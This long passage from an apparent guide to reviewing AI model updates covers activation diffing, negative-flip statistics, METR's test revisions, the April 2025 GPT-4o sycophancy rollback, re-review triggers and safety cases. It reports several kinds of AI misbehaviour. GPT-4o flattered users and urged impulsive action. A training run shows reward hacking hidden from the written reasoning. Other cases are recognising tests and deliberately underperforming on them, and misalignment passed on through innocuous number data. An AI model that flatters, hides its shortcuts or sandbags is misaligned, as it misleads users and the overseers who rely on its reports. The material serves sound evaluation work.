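Some changes are visible without a dictionary. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) examined 33 models, each fine-tuned on one narrow subject, such as false facts about baking. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 random web texts, averaged the difference in activity over the first five tokens, and converted the result into words. For one model, which had acquired a preference for cats from training only on lists of numbers, the words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers added the difference to this model's activity and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it began writing about cat coffee.

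The researchers gave this information to an AI agent, which could also ask both models five questions. The agent identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the models. An agent without the information did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. The traces remained readable when the researchers used a much earlier baseline, from before the model's chatbot training, so a reviewer who has skipped several updates might still find them.

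The researchers themselves raise the main objection, which is that every example in such a training set concerns the same subject, so the model can improve slightly by representing that subject all the time, even when processing unrelated text. When they mixed in an equal amount of ordinary text, the agents could no longer reliably name the subject. This also made some models learn the false facts less well, but that effect was usually smaller. Broad chatbot training left little or no trace.

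A model usually learns many things at once in a real update, so real updates are more like the mixed training than the narrow training. The objection also applies to *Delta-Crosscoder*, since its ten test models belong to the same families as these 33. A contractor who fine-tunes a model only on insurance claims could well leave a readable trace, but the insurer would mostly learn from it that the training was about insurance claims.

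### Access, cost and use before release

All these methods need both sets of weights, so for closed models normally only the developer can use them. An outside reviewer could ask the developer to run the comparison and hand over the exclusive features, with example passages and steering results, without sharing the weights. But the developer would then control which features the reviewer sees.

Comparing small models takes a modest amount of computing. For each pair of models, Jiralerspong and Bricken used three Nvidia H100 processors for a day to collect activity and one for another day to train the crosscoder. Labelling and checking the features took about 500,000 queries to Claude Opus 4.1 per comparison. The averaging method needs far less computing because it runs each model on only 50,000 tokens, compared with 100 million for the crosscoder. Leading commercial models are much larger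 than any tested here and would need more computing, and someone must also investigate the results.

Feature labels can be wrong or too broad. In one test, a language model matched labels to the passages that activate each feature correctly about 88% of the time. The software labelled one GPT-OSS feature "OpenAI", but steering showed that its meaning was narrower, because strengthening the feature made the model claim to be ChatGPT. Reviewers should therefore treat a label as a suggestion for what to test.

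Anthropic has reported using such comparisons before a release. Its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) has a section on "internals based diffing", part of a study of how the model's internal representations changed during training. *Tim Hua's Shortform* summarises the finding that features related to evaluations, including one for AI safety, became active more often in the later stages of training, and that the model became more aware that it was being tested. A comparison of behaviour alone might have shown only an improvement. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) also covers the effect of later training on "transgressive actions" in its analysis of that model's internals.

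Both studies follow one model through its training. A customer deciding whether to upgrade to the next release would need the same analysis with the previous release as the baseline.

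## Tracking regressions in evaluation results

Comparing weights and internal activity can suggest what to test, but most approvals are still based on test scores. An updated model usually gets some questions right that the old one got wrong, and others wrong that the old one got right. The score reflects only the net change, so a new model that gets 82% on a test where the old one got 80% may still fail at things the old one could do.

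### Counting the answers an update loses

A negative flip is a test item that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. Suppose a reviewer runs both models on the same 1,000 items:

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 750 | 50 | 800 |
| Old model wrong | 70 | 130 | 200 |
| Total | 820 | 180 | 1,000 |

The new model gained 70 items and lost 50. The negative flip rate is the share of the old model's right answers that the update lost:

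negative flip rate = lost / right under the old model = 50 / 800 = 6.25%

Some researchers divide by all the items instead, which gives 5% here, so anyone comparing published rates should check the definition.

The net gain of 20 items could still be chance. To find out, the reviewer can set aside the 880 items on which the models agree, because these don't favour either model. If the two models were equally good, each of the other 120 items would be as likely to be a gain as a loss. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split is from an even one:

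(gained − lost)² / (gained + lost) = (70 − 50)² / (70 + 50) = 3.33

A value of at least 3.84 would arise by chance about 5% of the time, and a value of at least 3.33 about 7% of the time, so the improvement is plausible but uncertain. If the new model had gained 25 items and lost 5, the score would still have risen by 20 items, but the test would give 13.3, and a value that high would arise by chance less than once in a thousand tries.

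A reviewer who has only the totals, 800 and 820, can't tell these two cases apart. The usual test for comparing two totals gives a probability of about 25% in both, because it ignores that the models answered the same questions. Reviewers should therefore ask developers for item-by-item results.

The 50 lost items are worth reading whether or not McNemar's test shows a significant change. The test compares the number of losses with the number of gains, so a model that lost 50 items and gained 50 would have a test statistic of zero. If 30 of the lost items were about filing deadlines, the travel insurer would have a serious problem even though the overall score had gone up.

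### Separating real losses from noise

A model's answers vary from run to run, so some of the 50 losses may be due to chance. To account for this, *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) tested four small models on the same 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times each, covering the updates from Llama 3 to 3.1 and from Qwen 2.5 to 3. It used a method from clinical psychology for deciding whether a patient has really improved, which estimates how much scores vary by chance and counts only larger changes. A question counted as changed only if the number of right answers out of ten differed by at least two.

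Qwen 3 scored 2.8 points higher than its predecessor overall. It improved on 306 questions and got worse on 254. On balance, it improved in physics, economics and psychology but got worse in law. An insurer that upgraded because of the overall score would have got a model that was worse at law.

For the Llama update, Cacioli also tried the usual shortcut of asking each question once, at a temperature of zero. This method flagged 329 questions as changed, but 83 of them (25%) had not changed by the ten-answer standard. It also missed 179 (42%) of the 425 questions that had changed by that standard.

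These two percentages depend on a lenient standard. If a model has a 50% chance of getting a question right, two sets of ten answers from it will differ by two or more correct answers about half the time, so some of Cacioli's "reliable" changes must be noise as well. The paper also gives two different totals for the Llama questions that changed, 426 and 591. The Qwen result is more convincing because the median change was nine answers out of ten.

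Asking each question ten times is still a good habit. METR, which tests how well models complete long tasks, typically has each model attempt each task eight times (METR, 2026). Suppose the insurer's model stated the filing deadline in ten out of ten answers in September and in five out of ten in December. If nothing had changed, a split that uneven would occur only about 3% of the time. But the insurer has 60 questions, so one or two results like this could be luck. The reviewer can find out by asking that question fifty more times.

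Whole tests raise false alarms in the same way. A reviewer who runs 40 independent tests on an unchanged model, and flags any result that chance would produce less than 5% of the time, will get two false alarms on average and has an 87% chance of getting at least one. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so a result is flagged only if chance would produce it less than 0.125% of the time. This lowers the chance of any false alarm to about 5%, but it also makes real regressions harder to detect. Under a strict correction, the 3% drop that led Anthropic to withdraw its length limits for Claude Code might well have been dismissed.

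A more practical approach is to repeat the flagged tests with new questions, since a false alarm rarely happens twice. The reviewer can also decide in advance which few tests would block approval, and correct for multiple comparisons only among those.

### Predicting and preventing lost answers

Live questions don't come with an answer key, so it would be useful to have some warning sign that an update has spoiled a particular answer. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for one. They studied six updates to Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma models with 7 to 9 billion weights, on six benchmarks of multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. Here are some of the losses they found:

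| Update | Test | Change in accuracy (points) | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | GSM8K (school mathematics) | +3.1 | 31 of 1,196 (2.6%) |
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | +2.1 | 365 of 1,245 (29.3%) |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | MMLU-Pro | −0.6 | 277 of 951 (29.1%) |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | MMLU-Pro | +14.2 | 217 of 880 (24.7%) |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | MATH (competition mathematics) | +1.8 | 248 of 449 (55.2%) |

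Even the new Gemma model, which scored 14 points higher than the old one, missed a quarter of the questions the old one had answered correctly. Some of those lost answers were probably lucky guesses, since the old models got only about 30% to 40% of the MMLU-Pro questions right and had to answer without working through the problem first.

Sheng and Lu tested two kinds of warning sign. One was uncertainty, such as the model giving a low probability to the answer it chose. The other was disagreement between the versions, such as the old model giving the new model's answer a much lower probability than the new model did. They measured how often each sign ranked a lost answer as riskier than a kept one. Guessing would do this 50% of the time.

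The new model's confidence worked well as a signal on MMLU-Pro, scoring 82% to 85%. Disagreement signals helped more often on programming and the harder mathematics test, but not for every update. No signal was best in every case, and combining several rarely beat the best single one.

The setup also helped confidence score well, because Sheng and Lu had first removed every question that the old model got wrong, which a customer can't do without an answer key. On the full set of questions, confidence scored only 59% to 63%, presumably because a model is also unsure about questions that both versions get wrong.

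They then tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. In the three cases they describe, the best disagreement sign lowered accuracy slightly in one, left it unchanged in another, and raised it by 1.8 points in the third, or about three programming problems out of 164. They had also picked the signs after seeing the results. A customer would learn more by writing an answer key for a few hundred of its own questions and running both versions on them. This also works for closed models, while the signs need access to a model's internal numbers.

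Earlier research mostly tried to prevent negative flips. In 2021, Yan and colleagues studied them in image classifiers, and Xie and colleagues studied them in language software. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) explains that Xie's group set a limit on the negative flip rate and approximated that limit by training the new model partly to imitate the old one. Other groups kept the old model running and either chose between the two models' answers or blended them. In 2024, Echterhoff and colleagues reduced negative flips by up to 40% with an adapter, a small trained addition to the model.

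Also in 2024, Chen and colleagues documented that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% between March and June 2023. This drop was visible in the total score, without counting flips.

Some updates are more likely than others to cause regressions. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) explains that classifiers are most likely to start making mistakes on inputs they used to get right when new categories are added. If the insurer's software sorts messages into claims and complaints, and someone adds a category for refunds, the reviewer should recheck messages that it used to sort correctly. Teaching a model to say "I don't know" carries a similar risk, because the model may start saying it in reply to questions it used to answer correctly.

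### When the test changes too

Everything so far assumes that both versions took the same test, but developers also revise their tests. Even small differences in a test or how it is run can apparently determine whether a small update looks like an improvement or a regression. Sheng and Lu found that Llama 3.1 was 0.6 points worse than Llama 3 on MMLU-Pro, while Cacioli found it 1.6 points better. They used different selections of questions from the benchmark, and Cacioli averaged ten answers at a higher temperature, while Sheng and Lu took one.

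The remedy depends on which part of the test changed.

| Change to the test | Example | How to make the comparison fair |
|---|---|---|
| Grader | The insurer's grader used to accept any deadline and now requires the correct one | Grade the old model's saved answers again |
| Questions | The insurer adds 40 questions about medical claims | Run the old model on the new questions, or compare only the questions that both tests share |
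| Harness, prompt or settings | The test now gives the model a search tool | Run the old model again in the new setup |

If the harness, prompt or settings changed, the reviewer always has to run the old model again. If only the grader changed, or enough of the questions stayed the same, the reviewer can use the old model's saved answers. This is another reason to save full answers and not just scores.

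In January 2026, METR changed several parts of its time horizon evaluation together (METR, 2026). A model's "time horizon" is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15, and changed the definition or estimated human time of 53 others, so the suite grew from 170 tasks to 228. Some of the old tasks were confusing, were easy to cheat on, or had scoring errors. METR also replaced Vivaria, its own testing software, with Inspect, which the UK's AI Security Institute developed. It then re-estimated the time horizons of 14 existing models.

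| Model | Old test (minutes) | New test (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Someone who compared o3's time horizon on the old test with GPT-5's on the new one would conclude that time horizons had more than doubled, from 94 minutes to 214. GPT-5's time horizon was about 1.5 times as long as o3's when both were measured on the old test, and about 1.8 times as long on the new one. The revision also reduced METR's estimate of how long time horizons have taken to double since 2023, from 165 days to 131.

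METR attributes most of the movement to the new tasks and to chance. The estimates are imprecise (GPT-5's original range was 68 to 281 minutes), and most of the new ones fall inside the old ranges. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty. To find out how much the software mattered, it ran three models in all four combinations of tasks and software:

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
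|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

Switching from Vivaria to Inspect cut o3's time horizon on the old tasks by 16 minutes, and tests that paired the scores by task confirmed that o3 and GPT-4o had done significantly better in Vivaria. On the new tasks, the switch made almost no difference. If METR had run only the old tasks in Vivaria and the new tasks in Inspect, it could not have separated the effect of the software from the effect of the tasks.

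METR left out 19 of its 33 earlier models. Some were no longer available, some would have needed major changes to the software, and others had been too far behind the best models of their time to affect the trend. A reviewer can run into the same obstacles, so it is best to run the old model on a new test before the provider withdraws the model. If that is no longer possible, the reviewer can still compare results on the unchanged questions. By METR's counts, 102 of its tasks were identical in both suites.

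The January suite also soon became too easy, because it had relatively few tasks that the newest models couldn't do. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came in November. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one of the new tasks, models designed new AI tests, and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. Such results depend on who judges them, so the same people should grade the work of both versions of a system without knowing which version produced it.

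### When a problem disappears from the results

A score can also improve because the test has stopped detecting the problem. Google reported an example with its Gemini 4 Argon model in October 2026. It involved reward hacking, in which a model in training earns a high score by a shortcut instead of doing the task, for instance by writing a program that works only on the examples the grader checks. Many models reason in writing before they answer and often mention such shortcuts in that reasoning, so developers read it to find them.

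Google looked back at a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts had accidentally applied to the written reasoning too. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Terms related to hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of hacking in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

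A reviewer who compared only the reasoning would have reported a large improvement. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26% as the signs of them, the number the model took without mentioning them roughly quadrupled. In a similar run where the penalty could not act on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. This is one small run and one comparison, so the exact figures may not carry over to other models. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this result as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

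Reviewers should check the solutions as well as the reasoning, and ask the developer whether training rewarded or penalised what the test measures. Cheng also points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is better than any current model at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released it, because the benchmark for that ability did not exist yet. Running a new test on an old model can therefore show that an earlier approval relied on weaker evidence than the reviewer thought.

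Models that recognise tests cause a related problem. Suppose the old and new versions of a model both give unsafe answers to 10% of the difficult questions they classify as real and 2% of those they classify as tests. The only difference is that the new version recognises more tests.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions that the model recognises as tests | 20% | 60% |
| Unsafe answers to those questions | 2% | 2% |
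| Unsafe answers to the others | 10% | 10% |
| Unsafe answers in the whole test | 8.4% | 5.2% |

The invented scores show a clear improvement in safety, but customers would get as many unsafe answers as before. Real models do recognise tests, as Williams and colleagues found with GPT-5.2 and Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Neither finding shows how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, which is the figure a reviewer most needs.

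Recognition can also distort results in the other direction, if a model deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous abilities and so appears safer than it is. The chapter on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on both recognition and deliberate underperformance. Dragan and Popa also report that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to do so. This result is reassuring only to the extent that the model did not recognize them as tests.

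A reviewer can reduce the problem by building tests from real conversations, which models seldom mistake for tests. It also helps to estimate how often each version recognises the test, and to compare scores on questions that neither recognised. But the estimate usually relies on the model's statements or written reasoning, and the Gemini run showed that a model can stop mentioning something while still doing it.

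### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's best-known regression got through a review that included tests, expert opinion and a trial with real users. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT made the model sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

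The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward in training based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company then ran its usual checks:

| Check | What OpenAI looked at | Result |
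|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Mathematics, programming, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus sensitive subjects such as suicide | Did not stop the launch |
| Expert testers | How the model felt in long use | Some said it seemed slightly off |
| A/B test, in which a small group of users gets the new version | Ratings, preferences between answers, and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

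None of the tests that could block a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged it, and the company's researchers were studying related subjects such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. The testers had discussed the risk before, but this time they were more concerned about the change in tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy.

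OpenAI launched an update that had good results even though a few experts felt it was "slightly off", and later called this "the wrong call". The decision is understandable, since the experts' concern was a vague reason to overrule good results. But the A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked, because it counted thumbs-up ratings, which the model had also been rewarded for in training. People often like to hear that they are right, so a more sycophantic model could be expected to do well in both training and the A/B test.

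The testers' unease could have led to a better test. Someone could have written fifty messages in which a user describes a bad plan and asks for an opinion, then counted how often each version approved of the plan. That would have taken a day or two, and the old version was still available. A reviewer who hears that a model feels wrong should ask the tester for the conversation that caused the feeling, then look for more like it.

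The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night to limit the damage, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A reviewer who tested ChatGPT during the rollback might have got either the new model with the revised prompt or the old model.

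OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle, so it did not announce it in advance, and it gave little detail in the release notes about what had changed. Afterwards, it promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give testers' impressions more weight, and in some cases let volunteers try an update before launch. Problems with personality, reliability, deception or invented facts could now block a launch even if the A/B results were good.

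OpenAI has since kept only part of the promise about announcements. Its release notes mention changes in tone, but they omitted the changes in refusals that AI Watchman recorded later in 2025, and their explanation of the accidental cut in thinking time in early 2026 came late. OpenAI's newer method of replaying recent conversations addresses a weakness of the 2025 review, because it doesn't depend on whether users liked the answers. In October 2026, eighteen months after the rollback, OpenAI was still adjusting its models to flatter people less.

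## Deciding which changes need a new review and writing the changelog

OpenAI reviewed the GPT-4o update before launch, but many updates get much less attention because a full review of every one is impractical. A re-review trigger is a rule that requires a new review after a certain kind of change or amount of time. It is best to write the rule before the update exists, because the people who decide whether an update is minor often want to ship it.

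### Five kinds of trigger

| Trigger | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Six months since the last review | Everything that happens in the meantime |
| Training compute | Four times as much as at the last review | Cheap fine-tuning, new prompts, new tools |
| Measured capability | A large rise on a benchmark | Changes in manner or honesty |
| Changed use | The insurer lets the system settle claims | A new model doing the old job |
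| Changed safeguards | The provider loosens a filter | A stronger model behind the same filter |

A time limit is the easiest trigger for a new review to check, but a short one can lead to hasty work. Anthropic's first safety framework required tests every three months. Anthropic (2026) reports on its policy updates page that it once finished them three days late to get better results from the model. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months, saying the shorter one had made teams test often instead of testing well. The longer interval makes sense for slow, expensive tests of weapons knowledge, but a model that changes monthly can go through six versions in that time.

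The same revision also required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which is training compute adjusted for better methods. Whether such a rule requires a new assessment depends on the baseline. Suppose each of six updates multiplies effective compute by 1.3. The total reaches 3.7 times the level at the last full assessment after the fifth update and 4.8 times after the sixth, so the sixth requires a new assessment. If each update were compared only with the previous release, none would come near a fourfold increase.

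A capability trigger can also stop working if someone redefines the threshold. In July 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research. Under the new definition, AI progress at a constant or slowing pace does not cross the threshold, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI tools. Anthropic published defensible reasons for the change, but a reviewer should still record the threshold's version with each result.

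### Current rules at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

Anthropic dropped the compute rule when it rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in 2026. Its current rules are in version 3.4 (2026), and Google DeepMind's are in version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). OpenAI's equivalent is its Preparedness Framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists version 2, from April 2025, as the version in use in December 2025.

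| Developer | What requires a new assessment | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Three to six months since the last Risk Report; public release of a "significantly more capable" model; an internal model that could pose significantly greater risks | All models whose relevant risks Anthropic has publicly analysed |
| OpenAI | A new frontier model; a large advance in agents; an update with an unexpectedly large gain; a significant change in how people can use a model, such as permission to fine-tune it | The existing reports on capabilities and safeguards |
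| Google DeepMind | "Meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance", if these could also undermine the reasons for accepting the risk | The last checkpoint that had a full assessment |

Under both Anthropic's and Google's baselines, small gains add up until someone does a new analysis. But each company decides what counts as "significantly" or "materially". *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the April revision, welcomes several changes but criticises the framework for still relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

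Google looks for such gains after a round of post-training, the training that follows the main run. It considers the model's origin, size and benchmark scores, and may run a light version of its tests for dangerous abilities. Adding a tool or allowing more thinking time involves no post-training, so it might not prompt this check. OpenAI's rule covers such changes more directly.

Anthropic also promises to keep to the safeguard practices described in each Risk Report or to report noteworthy changes, including temporary ones, usually in the next report. Readers could therefore learn of a weakened safeguard only months after the change.

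All three frameworks concern catastrophic risks. The sycophantic GPT-4o update would probably not have met any of their triggers, because it changed the model's manner without making it much more capable. The travel insurer therefore needs its own list of triggers, which might include any new snapshot, any edit to the system prompt, any change to memory, and any use beyond answering questions about claims.

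### Legal duties in the EU and California

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but signing it gives a developer a recognised way to show that it complies with the AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed. The code's safety chapter covers the most capable models and requires a written framework for the company and a Model Report for each model.

Signatories have to reassess the framework at least every twelve months, or sooner if they have reason to think it is inadequate or that they aren't following it. Every revision needs a version number, a date and a changelog that explains how and why the text changed.

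The Model Report needs an update when something materially undermines the reasons for accepting the model's risks. The code's examples include further post-training, new tools, more computing power per answer, changed use, serious incidents, and evidence that the original tests were misleading. A developer that makes such a change deliberately has to finish the new assessment before releasing the change. Companies must update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when a model hasn't changed. These updates need a changelog too, but the full reports go to the EU's AI Office, so customers may see only a summary or nothing.

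Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines for the AI Act, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model normally becomes the provider responsible for the modified model only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. The insurer's contractor would use far less. The test is easy to apply, but like other compute thresholds, it can miss small modifications that greatly change a model's behavior. Training on 6,000 examples of insecure code was enough to make one model praise dictators. If the original developer trains its own model further, the result counts as the same model under the guidelines, and the developer's duties continue.

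High-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, come under separate rules that take effect later. The provider needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that affects compliance and was not foreseen in the first assessment, or one that alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning, changes that the provider planned and documented at the start don't count as substantial modifications.

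California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to publish a transparency report when they release a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The law doesn't define that phrase, but large developers must explain in their frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial. They must also review the framework every year and, if they change it materially, publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

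A company can therefore set its own trigger, but once a large developer publishes one in its framework, SB 53 requires the developer to follow it. Gallagher argues that this is too weak because the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation and no independent party checks compliance.

### Approving a range of changes in advance

American medical device law lets manufacturers avoid some repeat reviews. Since 2022, they have been able to ask the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. They can then make changes that stay within the plan without a new application. Under FDA guidance, a plan should have three parts, shown here with an invented example for the insurer's help desk.

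| Part of the plan | What the insurer might write |
|---|---|
| Description of the changes | Staff may reword greetings and switch the reasoning effort between medium and high |
| Protocol for making and testing them | Ask each of the 60 test questions ten times; keep the old version if the deadline is missing from more than 1% of the answers that need it |
| Assessment of their impact | Lower effort may cause omissions, and the test above should detect them |

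The device has to keep its intended use, and a change outside the plan generally needs a new application. When a manufacturer later seeks clearance for a device by comparing it with an existing one, it has to use the version the FDA cleared, not one changed under the plan. This keeps changes made under the plan from gradually lowering the baseline.

This suits changes that someone can describe narrowly and test well, such as retraining an image classifier on pictures from a new scanner. It works poorly for a new snapshot of a general-purpose model, because the insurer can't list in advance everything that might change, and a plan that permitted "any update from our provider" would do little to limit the changes.

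### The Gemini 3 Deep Think dispute

Version 3.0 of Google's framework promised a new evaluation after a material increase in performance. In February 2026, Google and the Midas Project disagreed about whether the upgrade to Gemini 3's Deep Think mode, which works on a problem for longer, had met this trigger. The mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind (2026) notes that ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, verified the scores.

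Google first replied that the evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, then said it had also done additional ones. The Midas Project suspected that Deep Think was already running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was released a week later. If so, the public had been using an unannounced frontier model.

Google's first reply has some support. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), a short document on the model's abilities, limits and safety tests, describes Deep Think as "an optional setting" of that model. OpenAI reasoned the same way in June 2025 when it released o3-pro, a version of o3 that thinks for longer. It referred readers to o3's safety report because the underlying model was the same. The comparison with 31.1% also exaggerates the effect of the upgrade, because Deep Think itself raises scores. The first Gemini 3 Deep Think had already scored 45.1% in November 2025.

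But that leaves a rise from 45.1% to 84.6%, a material increase by any ordinary reading. *Google launches Gemini 3.1 Pro AI model across major platforms* (Swagath, 2026) also gives some support to the Midas Project's suspicion, since it describes the upgraded Deep Think as the technical foundation of Gemini 3.1 Pro. This suggests the two shared more than a name, though it doesn't prove they used the same weights.

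Google's practice with other models makes its reply harder to accept. The previous Deep Think had its own model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025). Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* relied on Gemini 3 Pro's safety results because Flash was less capable. That argument is sound, because if a stronger model can't give dangerous help, a weaker one probably can't either. But for the upgraded Deep Think, Google had to argue from a weaker system to a stronger one.

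Which model Deep Think ran on may also matter less than both sides assumed. Under its April 2026 framework, Google counts two versions as the same model if their abilities come mainly from the same original training run, but it still promises to check new versions. By that standard, Deep Think could have been Gemini 3 Pro and still have needed a new assessment. Google's second reply is therefore more relevant. If the additional evaluations covered the risks in the framework, the safety concern largely disappears, but outsiders can't judge this without the results.

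The April version also appears to narrow the trigger for a full assessment. A material increase in performance now requires one only if Google believes the increase could undermine the reasons for accepting the model's risks. The wording Gallagher quotes from version 3.0 has no such condition. Google's list of changes mentions only "more detail on our risk management process", so a reader relying on it would probably miss this change.

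### Small edits with large effects

The size of an edit is an unreliable guide to how closely to review it. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a snapshot of o4-mini less than a week after deploying it. The update was meant to improve the length of answers, but automatic monitoring detected a rise in content flags, which mark possible violations of the rules. A reviewer who judged the update by its purpose would have classed it as cosmetic. A rise in flags, complaints or refusals is therefore a useful trigger for a new review, because it doesn't depend on anyone predicting what a change will do.

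Training data can be just as misleading. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found that a model can pass on a trait through data that seems to have nothing to do with it. The main experiment went as follows:

1. Tell a model, the "teacher", that it loves owls.
2. Have it continue lists of random numbers, and remove any answer that contains anything other than numbers in the requested format.
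3. Fine-tune a "student", a fresh copy of the same original model, on 10,000 of these lists.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student named the owl in more than 60% of its answers, up from 12% before the training. In another experiment, training on insecure code had made the teacher misaligned. The researchers also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The student still gave misaligned answers to almost 10% of a set of open questions, compared with less than 1% for students of ordinary teachers.

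The reason is mathematical. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same weights, and learning to love owls moves the teacher's weights by a small step t. On unrelated text, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jt, where J is a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. Training the student to copy those outputs moves its weights by

s = αJᵀJt

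where α is a small positive number. Multiplying the matching entries of s and t and adding them up shows whether the two steps point the same way:

s · t = α‖Jt‖²

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever text it copies. If the text reflects the teacher's change at all, the student moves towards the teacher. The argument holds for one small step and requires both models to start from the same weights. In the experiments, the effect largely disappeared when the student came from a different model family.

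These experiments used data from a single teacher with one strong trait, so they don't show how often this happens in ordinary training. But they mean that reading the new training data or counting its examples can't rule out a change in behaviour. Language models that inspected the data couldn't reliably detect the trait either. If the insurer's contractor used a model to write the practice questions, the insurer should ask which one, and require a broad behavioural test if that model is from the same family as the one being trained.

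### Linking each claim to its evidence

Once a trigger has been met, the reviewer has to decide how much of the review to repeat. A safety case can help. This is a structured argument, with evidence for every claim, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers have long written safety cases for aircraft and nuclear plants, and Google requires one when a model reaches any of the company's critical capability levels.

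A safety case written once goes out of date as the system changes. *Dynamic Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) proposes keeping it current by linking each claim to the parts of the system and the test results it relies on. Some claims also have a measurable indicator with a limit. When a part changes or an indicator passes its limit, software marks the claims that may no longer hold, and people then decide whether to retest, revise the argument or withdraw the system. The paper includes a worked example on cyberattack abilities, but no trial of whether reviewers miss fewer problems with this method.

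For the insurer, the main claim is that the help desk is acceptable for questions about claims. It could rest on four others:

| Claim | Evidence | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It gives the filing deadline when a customer needs it | 60 saved answers | Weights, system prompt, reasoning effort |
| 2. It never promises that the insurer will pay | 15 test conversations | Weights, system prompt |
| 3. It keeps no health details after a conversation | Memory is off | Harness |
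| 4. Staff notice serious mistakes within a week | Weekly check of 50 conversations | Number of customers, staff time |

If the provider replaces the model, claim 1, claim 2 and the main claim are in doubt. The reviewer repeats the 60 questions and finds the deadlines, which restores claim 1, but must hold new conversations about payment before restoring claim 2 and the main claim. If the provider turns memory on by default, only claim 3 and the main claim are in doubt. If the number of customers doubles, staff have to ask whether 50 conversations a week are still enough.

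The method works only if the table's links are complete. Suppose the new model starts copying customers' medical details into the notes it attaches to each claim. Claim 3 is now false, but nobody marked it, because the table doesn't link it to the weights. To catch such cases, the reviewer can run a broad behavioural diff on every new model and add a link whenever the diff shows unexpected behaviour. This is better than linking every claim to the weights, which would reopen the whole case with each new snapshot. The table saves the most work when the change is to a prompt, a setting or a safeguard.

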